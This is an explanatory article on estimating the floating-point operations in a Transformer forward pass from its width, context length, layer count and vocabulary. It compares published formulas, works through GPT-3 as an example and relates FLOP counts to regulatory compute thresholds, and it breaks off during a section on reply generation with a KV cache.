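# Estimating Transformer FLOPs from Width, Context Length and Layer Count, and the Use of FLOP Counts in Compute Thresholds

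## What a FLOP count measures and which parts of a Transformer it covers

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text by doing a very large number of multiplications and additions. The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on a few design choices, so anyone who knows them can estimate the total by hand. Some laws impose duties on a developer once training a model has taken more than a set number of floating-point operations. The thresholds are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26.

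FLOP counts are appealing because a developer can estimate them before training starts, and because models trained with more arithmetic have generally been more capable. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI development, starts from that observation. The estimates all concern the Transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that underlies today's large language models.

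### FLOPs, FLOP/s and the factor of two

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It stores some digits and an exponent, so one format can represent both very large and very small values. A FLOP is one operation on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The plural, FLOPs, refers to an amount of computation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, which is a speed, like kilometres per hour.

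*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the speed of NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 chip as 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s for matrix arithmetic in a 16-bit number format. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 1.9×10^20 FLOPs per chip. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly 141 years to reach 10^25 FLOPs. Developers use thousands of chips at once, and no chip runs at its peak speed the whole time.

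Terms for an amount of computation are easily confused with terms for speed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports training work in "PF-days", a unit of work whose name includes a speed. One PF-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, 8.64×10^19 FLOPs, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^20. Many documents also write "FLOPS", with a capital S, without saying whether they mean work or speed. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* uses "FLOPS" for an amount of work, and NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* also uses it for a chip's speed.

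Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this pair of operations a multiply-accumulate or multiply-add, and modern chips carry it out as a single instruction. Whether it counts as one operation or two is a matter of convention. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), a paper on training methods, calls two the standard choice. Epoch AI counts the pair as two because chip makers usually do so when they state peak speeds, and a count of work is comparable with those speeds only if it follows the same convention.

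Some sources still count a multiply and an add together as one FLOP, as numerical analysts did around 1980. Detectron2's *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count*, a tool that counts operations automatically, uses this convention, and so does *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026). Either convention is valid, but mixing them introduces a factor-of-two error, which can change whether a count near a legal threshold falls above or below it. For example, 6×10^24 multiply-adds are 1.2×10^25 FLOPs when multiplies and adds are counted separately, which puts the total above a threshold of 10^25.

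### Multiplying two matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying a 2-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-2 matrix gives a 2-by-2 result:

```
| 1  2  3 |     |  7   8 |     |  58   64 |
| 4  5  6 |  ×  |  9  10 |  =  | 139  154 |
                | 11  12 |
```

Each entry of the result combines one row of the left matrix with one column of the right matrix. The top-left entry is 1×7 + 2×9 + 3×11 = 58, which takes three multiplications and two additions. The result has four entries, each requiring five operations, so the whole multiplication takes 20 operations.

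The usual formula gives 24 because it counts one addition for every multiplication, since a chip can start each running total at zero and add all three products to it. *Counting flops*, a UT Austin course page, counts this way. Adding a dot product of length n (the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists) to an existing total takes n multiply-adds, or 2n FLOPs.

Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-p matrix gives a result with m×p entries. Each entry takes k multiply-adds, so the whole product takes about 2mkp FLOPs. The exact count is mp(2k − 1), because the first term in each entry doesn't have to be added to anything. For k = 3, the approximation is a fifth too high. For k = 4,096, a realistic size in a language model, the excess is about one part in 8,000, which is small enough to ignore.

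When m is 1, multiplying a single list of k numbers by a k-by-p matrix takes 2kp FLOPs. The matrix holds kp numbers, so this is two FLOPs per stored number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same accounting to a Transformer's learned numbers, called weights or parameters. A model with N parameters in such matrices therefore does about 2N FLOPs for each piece of text it processes, which is the parameter term of the FLOP count.

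### The path of a token through the model

The language models discussed here are "decoder-only" Transformers, which keep roughly half of the original two-part design, the part that produces text from left to right. The description below follows the standard account in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of V entries (50,257 for Kaplan and colleagues). The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, or list, of d numbers, where d is the width of the model (512 in the original Transformer). The model also receives the token's position in the text, in the simplest designs as a second vector added to the first.

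Looking up a row requires no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts it as zero FLOPs. The lookup can also be written as multiplying the matrix by a vector of zeros with a single one in it, for which the rule above gives 2Vd. A table in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that Hoffmann and colleagues used 2Vd in their 2022 scaling work, while Kaplan and colleagues used 4d. For V = 50,257 and a width of 1,600, these two counts of the same step are about 161 million and 6,400 FLOPs per token, respectively.

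The next step is attention, the part of the model in which tokens affect one another. The model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, then divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the model adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention can bring information from "chicken" and "road" into the vector for "it". The model runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original Transformer, with vectors of 64 entries). A fourth weight matrix, the output projection, combines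 their results into one vector of width d.

Two steps in this procedure, comparing queries with keys and summing the values, use no stored weights and instead multiply numbers that the model has just computed from the text. Their FLOPs per token grow with the context length n, the number of tokens processed together in one sequence, and make up the context term. Jurafsky and Martin put common context lengths between about 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, with special designs reaching millions. Since later tokens don't affect the result for an earlier one, a sequence of four tokens needs only 10 of its 16 possible query-key pairs. Full counting includes all 16 pairs, while causal counting includes only the 10 that are needed. For long sequences, the causal count is close to half the full count.

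After attention, a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. One weight matrix expands the vector, from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original design. An activation function then applies a simple non-linear formula to each number, and a second weight matrix brings the vector back to width d. For both attention and the feed-forward block, the model adds the output to the input and rescales the vector to keep its values in a steady range (normalisation).

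An attention block and a feed-forward block together form one layer. A layer's output has the same width as its input, so layers can be stacked. The layer count L ranges from 12 in the smallest GPT-3 model to 96 in the largest. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a d-by-V matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry, which takes 2dV FLOPs. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

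Many models reuse the embedding matrix for this last step. Each entry in the matrix then uses no FLOPs at the input and two at the output, which is one reason to state whether a parameter count includes embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of N because their results followed a cleaner trend without them.

A forward pass is the full computation from tokens to probabilities. In training and when reading a prompt, the model processes all n tokens at once by stacking their vectors into an n-by-d matrix, so the m in the multiplication rule becomes n. In training, a backward pass then computes how each weight should change.

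The notation for these quantities varies between sources. For example, D stands for the width of the model in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind researchers, but Kaplan and colleagues use it for the amount of training data.

| Quantity | Symbol | Kaplan and colleagues | How To Scale Your Model |
|---|---|---|---|
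| Width: length of the vector for each token | d | d_model | D |
| Context length: tokens processed together | n | n_ctx | T |
| Layer count | L | n_layer | L |
| Vocabulary size | V | n_vocab | V |
| Parameter count | N | N, without embeddings | in words; N is the number of heads |
| Training tokens, repeats included | D | D, for dataset size | in words |
| Training compute: total FLOPs spent on training | C | C | in words |

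### What the standard counts leave out

Nearly all published formulas count little besides matrix multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues omit activation functions, normalisation and biases (constants added to the result of a multiplication). *Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* (2025) also omits them, on the grounds that their FLOP counts are typically much smaller.

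*Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) gives formulas for the minor operations. Its formula for a common form of normalisation works out at seven FLOPs per number in the vector, or 28,672 FLOPs per token at a width of 4,096. Multiplying the same vector by one 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix takes about 33.6 million FLOPs, over a thousand times as many, and a layer contains several matrices of that size or larger. The FLOPs for normalisation grow in proportion to the width, while those for matrix multiplication grow with its square, so leaving out normalisation matters less in wider models.

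Softmax inside attention needs a separate check because its FLOP count grows with context length. The same paper counts about two FLOPs per attention score for softmax, and four times the length of a head's vectors for the two matrix multiplications around it. With vectors of length 64, softmax takes about 2 FLOPs per score and the multiplications take 256, so softmax adds less than 1% at any context length.

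In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) counted the FLOPs used by each type of operation when training one layer of BERT-large, a Transformer of width 1,024, on sequences of 512 tokens. Matrix multiplications made up 99.80% of the FLOPs, normalisation and softmax 0.17%, and all other operations 0.03%.

### Running time, memory, energy and quality

Ivanov and colleagues also timed that layer. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but took only 61% of the running time, with the other operations taking the remaining 39%.

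The cause is memory traffic. To normalise a vector, a chip has to fetch every number from memory, do a few operations on it and write it back, whereas in a large matrix multiplication it can use each number it fetches many times. NVIDIA's guides express this as FLOPs per byte moved. The company's older V100 chip can do about 139 FLOPs in the time it takes to move one byte. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices involves 2,730 FLOPs per byte, so arithmetic speed is the limit. If the second matrix has only 128 columns, the figure drops to 124 and memory speed becomes the limit. With a single column, NVIDIA puts the figure below 1. This is roughly what happens when a model writes a reply for one user, token by token. The parameter term is still 2N FLOPs per token, but most of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle.

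A chip can execute a different number of operations than the formula gives. Chips split a matrix into tiles of fixed size, and NVIDIA describes a case in which a matrix slightly too large for its tiles needs 0.39% more arithmetic by the formula than one that fits, but the chip performs 50% more.

On newer hardware, FLOP counts predict the running time of some operations less well. Blackwell chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but the units that compute the exponentials in softmax improved less. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, attention on these chips is now limited by exponentials and memory traffic. In *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, Hu (2026) replaced several non-linear functions with short polynomials that run on other circuits of the chip. Complete training steps ran 0.3% to 8.0% faster across four test cases. This change would not affect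 a standard FLOP count, which leaves those functions out.

The total also doesn't distinguish between number formats, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. In Epoch AI's data, however, the hardware in papers from 2021 had an average peak of 3.66×10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format, more than five times the 6.47×10^13 FLOP/s in the 32-bit format.

Energy use is also only loosely related to the FLOP count. Ivanov and colleagues trained a BERT layer 1.3 times as fast with essentially the same arithmetic by reorganising how data moved through the chip. They estimated that similar changes could have saved more than 120 megawatt-hours in training GPT-3.

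Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, but only when the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more training tokens. Two models can use the same number of FLOPs and differ a good deal in what they can do. The FLOP count also doesn't depend on the content of the training data, so training a model on a trillion tokens of random characters takes as many FLOPs as training it on a trillion tokens of textbooks.

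## The cost of one layer, operation by operation

Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-p matrix takes about 2mkp FLOPs, counting a multiply and an add as two FLOPs. The cost of a layer's forward pass follows from applying this rule to each of its matrix multiplications. The derivation assumes the standard shape, with vectors of width d, a sequence of n tokens, and a feed-forward block that widens each vector to 4d numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, states that all the GPT-3 models use this fourfold widening.

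### Attention

A layer receives n vectors of width d, which form an n-by-d matrix. To produce the queries, the model multiplies this matrix by a d-by-d weight matrix. That takes 2 × n × d × d FLOPs for the sequence, or 2d² per token. The keys and the values each need another d-by-d weight matrix, so the three projections take 6d² FLOPs per token.

The model then compares queries with keys separately in each of its h heads, where each query or key has d/h numbers. Each head multiplies an n-by-d/h matrix of queries by a d/h-by-n matrix of keys, which takes 2n²d/h FLOPs. All h heads together take 2n²d FLOPs for the sequence, or 2nd per token. The number of heads cancels out, so GPT-3, which has 96 heads of 128 numbers each, would need the same number of FLOPs for this step if it had 12 heads of 1,024 numbers.

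Each head computes a weighted sum of the values by multiplying an n-by-n matrix of softmax weights by an n-by-(d/h) matrix of values, which again takes 2·n·d FLOPs per token across all heads. The output projection then multiplies the heads' combined output by another d-by-d weight matrix, which takes 2d² FLOPs per token.

The comparison of queries with keys and the summing of values together make up the layer's context term, 4nd per token.

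### The feed-forward block and the total

The first feed-forward matrix is d-by-4d and the second is 4d-by-d. Each holds 4d² weights and takes 8d² FLOPs per token, so the block takes 16d², twice as many as the four attention projections together.

| Operation | Matrices multiplied (whole sequence) | Weights | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | (n × d) by (d × d), three times | 3d² | 6d² |
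| Query-key scores | (n × d/h) by (d/h × n), in each of h heads | none | 2nd |
| Weighted sum of values | (n × n) by (n × d/h), in each of h heads | none | 2nd |
| Output projection | (n × d) by (d × d) | d² | 2d² |
| Feed-forward, widening | (n × d) by (d × 4d) | 4d² | 8d² |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | (n × 4d) by (4d × d) | 4d² | 8d² |
| One layer, full counting | | 12d² | 24d² + 4nd |

For a layer of width 1,024 and a sequence of 1,024 tokens, 24d² is about 25.2 million FLOPs per token and 4nd is about 4.2 million.

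*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) contains the same derivation for a batch of B sequences. With width h and context length s, the forward pass through one layer takes 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h FLOPs, and dividing by the Bs tokens in the batch gives the last line of the table. The paper's formula for the whole model starts with 96 instead of 24 because it covers a training step that includes repeating the forward pass to save memory. Using 96 for a single forward pass would overestimate the FLOPs fourfold.

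The tables in *How To Scale Your Model* are also easy to misread. They give training FLOPs, which are three times the forward figures, so the entry for the attention projections has a factor of 24 where the forward pass has 8. They also assume a gated feed-forward block with three matrices.

### Full and causal counting

The 4nd in the table is the full count. Under causal counting, the token at position i has only i query-key pairs. Each pair takes 4d FLOPs per layer: 2d to compute the scores in all heads and 2d to add the weighted values. The context term for that token is therefore 4id, which ranges from 4d for the first token to 4nd for the last.

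A sequence has n(n+1)/2 such pairs. At 4d FLOPs each, they take 2n(n+1)d FLOPs, an average of 2(n+1)d per token. The 1 hardly matters for long sequences, so the usual causal figure is 2nd, and a layer takes 24d² + 2nd FLOPs per token. At 2,048 tokens, dropping the 1 lowers the context term by about 0.05%.

*What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) uses the exact count of pairs for processing a prompt. *Reviser* (2026), which describes a language model that edits its own text, also uses the exact count. It gives the forward pass over the entire sequence as L(12nd² + n²d + nd), counting a multiply and an add as one operation. Doubling this to count them separately and dividing by n gives L(24d² + 2(n+1)d) FLOPs per token, which matches the derivation above.

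How much arithmetic the chip does depends on the software. A simple attention program computes the full n-by-n grid of scores and then masks, or blanks out, the entries for later tokens. A more efficient program skips most of those entries. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) describes one such program for NVIDIA's H100 chip. The paper counts the FLOPs in a forward pass through attention as 4 × n² × head length × number of heads, which is 4n²d, and halves the result when a causal mask applies.

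Its predecessor, *FlashAttention-2* (2023), instead keeps the full formula for training so that its results remain comparable with earlier work, though it notes that the attention term could be halved under a causal mask. The choice also affects the reported speed of a training run, which researchers calculate by dividing counted FLOPs by running time. The full formula counts operations that the chip may have skipped, so the reported FLOP/s are higher, and the effect grows with context length.

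Papers differ on whether to count the attention scores that the causal mask removes. *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) counts them on the grounds that the mask does not affect the total, which is correct only for software that computes the masked entries. *CWM* (2025), which presents a language model for code, halves the term because causal attention needs half the scores. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on software for training models, also halves it, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* chooses the causal count as closer to best practice. For a decoder-only model, the causal count is the better estimate of the arithmetic that the method requires, and the full count is an upper bound. The full count is right for Transformers that let every token attend to the whole sequence. *Reviser* uses it for the part of a model that reads a complete input before output begins.

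The causal count also applies to text that a model writes one token at a time. If the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, each new token needs only its own projections and comparisons. As *Reviser* points out, the attention multiplications then add up to the same total as in one pass over the finished text. In *Understanding FLOPs-per-token estimates from OpenAI's scaling laws*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, one participant first assumed that the model had to process the whole prompt again for every token of the reply, but later found and corrected the mistake. The assumption makes the parameter term almost 700 times too large for the thread's example, a prompt of 2,048 tokens and a reply of 1,024.

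### From one layer to the whole model

The six weight matrices in the table's four weighted steps hold 12d² weights: 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward block. A model with L layers therefore has

N = 12Ld²

parameters, without embeddings. The parameter term, 24Ld², is therefore 2N. The context term is 4Lnd under full counting and 2Lnd under causal counting.

Kaplan and colleagues also give a version for models of other shapes, N ≈ 2dL(2a + f), where a is the combined width of the attention heads and f is the feed-forward width. With a = d and f = 4d, it reduces to 12Ld².

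The published sizes of the GPT-3 models provide a check on the formula. The smallest has 12 layers of width 768, so its layers hold 84.9 million weights. The embedding matrix adds 38.6 million and the position vectors add 1.6 million, for a total of 125.1 million, which matches the published figure of 125 million. N excludes the embedding matrix and position vectors, which make up almost a third of this model.

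The table of model shapes in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* appears to contain a misprint. It gives GPT-3 XL a width of 2,048 and 24 heads of 128 numbers each, for a combined head length of 3,072. With these values, the general formula gives about 1.5 billion parameters, including embeddings. With a combined length of 2,048, it gives 1.3 billion, the published size.

Biases and normalisation weights add little to the parameter count. A short program in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) counts them exactly, adding 13d parameters per layer to the 12d². For the largest GPT-3 model, the program gives a total of 174.6 billion parameters, of which 12Ld² accounts for 99.6%.

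Computing the output scores adds 2dV FLOPs per token. The model does this once, after the last layer, so these FLOPs don't grow with the number of layers. Training uses the scores at every position, because the model learns from its prediction at each one. Processing a prompt requires them only at the last position, so software can skip the others.

At the model's input, the embedding lookup only copies a row of a table, so *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) assigns it no FLOPs. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) treats its contribution as negligible. If the model adds a position vector to the token's vector, the addition takes d FLOPs, or 12,288 for the largest GPT-3 model.

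If a model reuses the embedding matrix for the output scores, its total parameter count includes that matrix once, so twice the published total is a good estimate of the parameter term plus the FLOPs for the output scores.

### Three published formulas

Kaplan and colleagues arrive at 2N + 2Lnd for the forward pass. This formula gives FLOPs directly, because the factor of two already covers the multiply and the add. Their description of the result as a number of "add-multiply operations" can be confusing, since it might suggest that each operation still stands for two FLOPs. Their table uses an undefined symbol, d_embd, in the row for the output projection. An answer in the Hugging Face thread identifies it as the model's width and confirms that the total leaves out both the embedding row and the row for the output scores.

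Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, count more steps. Their appendix gives costs for a whole sequence. Divided by n, and with h for the number of heads, the total per token is

2Vd + L(24d² + 4nd + 3hn) + 2dV.

The 4nd term counts both attention multiplications in full, and the 3hn term allows three FLOPs per score for softmax. The first term treats the embedding lookup as a multiplication, so it assigns the lookup as many FLOPs as the output scores. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the embedding matrices contribute little in large models. In small models, the lookup term is substantial. Their smallest listed model has 10 layers of width 640. With Chinchilla's vocabulary of 32,000, the lookup term comes to 41 million FLOPs per token, compared with 98 million for all the weights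 in the layers.

In an appendix, *Distillation Scaling Laws* compares these two accounts with the Megatron-LM formula and its own. Its approximate formula for a standard layer is 2N + 2Lnd + 2dV, which includes both the context term of Kaplan and colleagues and the output scores. The more detailed version adds 2.5 FLOPs per head and position for softmax, and 2d for the lookup.

The context terms of Kaplan and Hoffmann differ by a factor of two. The text accompanying the side-by-side table explains this better than the table does. It says that Kaplan's expression is consistent with an efficient causal computation, while Hoffmann's is consistent with attention in both directions. The table lists Kaplan's 2nd per layer under the query-key scores and leaves the entry for the sum of values blank, which could mislead readers into thinking that Kaplan and colleagues left out one of the two multiplications.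 The total doesn't show which reading is right, because one full multiplication takes 2nd FLOPs, and two multiplications at half the FLOPs take nd + nd, which is also 2nd.

Kaplan and colleagues don't settle the matter, since their table has a single row, labelled "Mask", for the whole step. Porian and colleagues favour the causal reading. They note that Hoffmann and colleagues, and later the Chinese developer DeepSeek, put the FLOPs for attention at twice Kaplan's figure, and suggest that both overlooked the causal structure. The correct context term for a causal model is 2Lnd, whatever the original reasoning was.

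Porian and colleagues also express this term as an equivalent number of weights. Since 2N + 2Lnd equals 2(N + Lnd), attention adds as many FLOPs as Lnd additional weights would. For GPT-3 at its full context length, that is about 2.4 billion weights on top of 174 billion.

### A forward pass of GPT-3

The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context length of 2,048 tokens. It uses the tokenizer of its predecessor GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The square of the width is 150,994,944, so

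N = 12 × 96 × 150,994,944 ≈ 1.739 × 10^11.

The following figures are calculations from this shape, with full counting.

| Operation | Formula per token | One layer | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 6d² | 9.06 × 10^8 | 8.70 × 10^10 |
| Query-key scores | 2nd | 5.03 × 10^7 | 4.83 × 10^9 |
| Weighted sum of values | 2nd | 5.03 × 10^7 | 4.83 × 10^9 |
| Output projection | 2d² | 3.02 × 10^8 | 2.90 × 10^10 |
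| Feed-forward block | 16d² | 2.42 × 10^9 | 2.32 × 10^11 |
| Output scores, once per model | 2dV | | 1.24 × 10^9 |
| Total | | 3.72 × 10^9 | 3.59 × 10^11 |

The parameter term is 3.48 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, or 97.0% of the total. The context term is 9.7 × 10^9, or 2.7%, and the output scores make up the remaining 0.3%. Doubling the published size of 175 billion parameters gives 3.5 × 10^11, within 3% of the detailed count.

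A full sequence of 2,048 tokens takes 2,048 × 3.588 × 10^11 ≈ 7.35 × 10^14 FLOPs. Causal counting halves the context term to 4.8 × 10^9 FLOPs per token and lowers the sequence total to 7.25 × 10^14. A B200 chip at its peak 16-bit speed would perform either number of operations in about a third of a second.

Even the causal figure is slightly too high for the real GPT-3, because its layers alternate between ordinary attention and a sparse form in which a token attends only to a band of nearby positions. If the 48 sparse layers used no FLOPs to compare tokens and sum values, the full count would fall by only 1.3%.

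The BigScience researchers chose ordinary attention for every layer of their planned model of more than 100 billion parameters. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) explains that sparse attention saves a negligible amount of compute at that scale, because the vast majority of the compute goes to the feed-forward layers. This is an overstatement for GPT-3's shape, where the feed-forward layers account for 65%. Sparse attention would still save little, because the attention projections take nearly all the rest and sparse attention doesn't reduce them.

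The table leaves out normalisation and activation functions, which would add about 0.03% to the FLOPs of a GPT-3 layer, by the estimates in *Cerebras-GPT*.

For this model, it hardly matters which of the published formulas one uses:

| Source | Formula per token | FLOPs per token | FLOPs per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 2N + 2Lnd | 3.527 × 10^11 | 7.22 × 10^14 |
| *Distillation Scaling Laws*, approximate formula | 2N + 2Lnd + 2dV | 3.540 × 10^11 | 7.25 × 10^14 |
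| Megatron-LM formula, forward pass only | 2N + 4Lnd + 2dV | 3.588 × 10^11 | 7.35 × 10^14 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2N + 4Lnd + 3Lhn + 4dV | 3.601 × 10^11 | 7.37 × 10^14 |

The highest figure exceeds the lowest by 2%. Omitting terms causes larger errors in smaller models, because the context term and the output scores make up more of their total. In *ForgeTrain*, the two attention multiplications that involve no weights account for 18.8% of the FLOPs of a model with half a billion parameters at a context length of 4,096, even with causal counting. *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports that, at the same context length, 2N alone falls short of its detailed count by 7.4% for a model with 12.6 billion parameters and by 39.7% for one with 103 million. In the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, with three layers of width 96, the matrix for the output scores holds 94% of the weights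 that take part in multiplications, so a count that omits it misses most of the computation.

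## How the cost changes with width, context length and layer count

A forward pass through a standard Transformer takes 24Ld² + 4Lnd FLOPs per token under full counting, plus 2dV for the output scores. The table shows the effect of doubling one number while the others stay fixed. The last column covers the query-key scores and weighted sums for a whole sequence of n tokens, which take 4Ln²d FLOPs in total.

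| Number doubled | Parameter term per token | Context term per token | Output scores per token | Context term, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width d | ×4 | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Layer count L | ×2 | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Context length n | ×1 | ×2 | ×1 | ×4 |

Causal counting halves the context term throughout, so the factors stay the same.

For the largest GPT-3 model at 2,048 tokens, with full counting and without the output scores, doubling the width multiplies the FLOPs per token by 3.95, and doubling the layer count multiplies them by 2. Doubling the context length multiplies them by only 1.03, because the context term is a small part of the total at 2,048 tokens.

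### When the context term catches up

Dividing the context term by the parameter term gives

4Lnd / 24Ld² = n/(6d)

under full counting, and n/(12d) under causal counting. The layer count cancels out. The first ratio also appears in the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, as the factor 1 + s/6h, where s is the context length and h the width.

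The next table works out both ratios for GPT-3's width and for a width of 2,048.

| Context length | d = 12,288, full | d = 12,288, causal | d = 2,048, full | d = 2,048, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 17% | 8.3% |
| 8,192 | 11% | 5.6% | 67% | 33% |
| 12,288 | 17% | 8.3% | 100% | 50% |
| 32,768 | 44% | 22% | 267% | 133% |
| 131,072 | 178% | 89% | 1,067% | 533% |

The two terms are equal when n = 6d under full counting and n = 12d under causal counting. For GPT-3's width, these context lengths are 73,728 and 147,456 tokens. For a width of 2,048, they are 12,288 and 24,576 tokens.

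*Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes a model with this smaller width and a long context. It has 20 layers of width 2,048, a context length of 128K tokens and 957 million active parameters, not counting embeddings. If all its layers used ordinary attention, the context term at full length would be about 11 times the parameter term under full counting. Most of its layers instead use linear attention, which takes less compute.

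The crossover depends on how many weights a layer has. *How To Scale Your Model* assumes a feed-forward block with three matrices of the usual size instead of two, which raises the parameter term from 24Ld² to 32Ld². The ratio becomes n/(8d), so the terms are equal at n = 8d, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of around 8,000. The chapter concludes that the quadratic cost of attention is not a huge obstacle to training large models on long contexts. That is reasonable for contexts of tens of thousands of tokens, but at a million tokens the ratio for a width of 8,192 is about 15 under the chapter's full counting.

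*HEXISEQ* (Liang, Jiang et al., 2026) lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as models with context windows of about a million tokens. A context window is only an upper limit, so with ordinary attention, a request of 2,000 tokens takes the same number of FLOPs whether the limit is 4,000 tokens or a million.

### Kaplan's width condition

Kaplan and colleagues leave the context term out of their estimate of training compute. They state that it is a "relatively small fraction of the total compute" when d > n/12. Under causal counting, the ratio of the context term to the parameter term is n/(12d), so this condition requires only that the context term be the smaller of the two. At d = n/12 the terms are equal, and leaving one out halves the estimate. The context term is small only when d is much larger than n/12, which they say was true of most of the models they studied.

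Most of their runs used 1,024 tokens, for which n/12 is about 85. A model of width 128, one of the smaller ones they trained, passes the test, but its context term is still 67% of its parameter term. At a width of 1,600, this falls to 5.3%. Their smallest model had 768 parameters, excluding embeddings. If it had the standard shape, N = 12Ld² limits its width to at most 8, so at 1,024 tokens its context term would be more than ten times its parameter term.

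For the context term to stay below a tenth of the parameter term, the width must be at least 0.83n under causal counting, or 1.67n under full counting. For a context length of 131,072 tokens, causal counting gives a minimum width of about 109,000, nearly nine times GPT-3's. The European Commission's guidance on counting training compute includes its own version of this width condition.

### Longer sequences, same number of training tokens

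Attention is called quadratic in context length because doubling the length of a single sequence quadruples its context term. Developers usually fix the total number of training tokens, though, so doubling the sequence length halves the number of sequences. The context term for the entire run therefore only doubles.

*Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023), which presents a way to spread one long sequence over many chips, gives a formula for this case. Raising the context length from n₁ to n₂ with the same training tokens multiplies the total FLOPs by

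(6d + n₂) / (6d + n₁)

under full counting. For smaller models, going from 4K to 1M tokens takes roughly 20 to 40 times as many FLOPs. For a hypothetical model of width 36,864, which the paper includes as a trillion-parameter example, the formula gives 5.6 times.

The paper also reports that extending GPT-3's context from 4K to 10M tokens, which it describes as a 3,072-fold increase, would take 162.6 times as many FLOPs. However, 3,072 times 4,096 tokens is 12.6 million tokens rather than 10 million. At exactly 10 million tokens, the formula gives a FLOP ratio of 129. Counting only the token pairs that causal attention uses would lower the 162.6 figure to 84.

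Once the context term dominates, training compute grows nearly in proportion to context length. *Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025), on Transformers that model turbulent flow, estimates that training a 5-million-parameter model on sequences of 1M tokens takes about as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on sequences of 57K tokens, given the same amount of data. Based on parameter counts alone, the larger model would take 200 times as much. According to the paper, the context term dominates when sequences are much longer than the width. By the ratio n/(6d), that term adds only 17% when the sequence is as long as the width, so it dominates only when the sequence is well over six times as long.

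### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

A model reads a prompt in one pass but writes a reply one token at a time. With the keys and values of earlier tokens stored in a KV cache, the token at position t takes

2N + 4Ltd

This FLOP count excludes the output scores. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) counts 4t times the head length for each head, which gives the same context term when summed over all heads and layers.

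Causal counting doesn't halve this figure, because the factor of one half is an average over the sequence and doesn't apply to a single token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two up in its derivation. Its expression for a single step is 2L times the context length times the width, which is half the correct count, though its formula for the whole reply has the correct factor of 4.

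Singh lists Llama-3-70B as having 80 layers, each with 64 query heads of 128 numbers, for a combined width of 8,192. Each stored position therefore adds 4 × 80 × 8,192 ≈ 2.6 million FLOPs to every new token. The parameter term is about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, so the context term equals it at about 53,000 tokens, close to the 6d estimate of 49,152. At 128,000 tokens, the context term is 2.4 times the parameter term.

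To get the total for a reply, let the prompt have p tokens and the reply m tokens. The pass over the prompt already produces the scores for the first token of the reply, and the last token never has to go back through the model. That leaves m − 1 passes, at positions p + 1 to p + m − 1. Adding them up gives

(m − 1) × [2N + 4Ld(p + m/2)].

The reply therefore takes as many FLOPs as it would if every token had a context of p + m/2, the prompt plus half the reply. The figures below are calculated for a 2,048-token prompt and a hypothetical model with GPT-3's width and layer count but a longer maximum context. They leave out the FLOPs for reading the prompt and computing the output scores.

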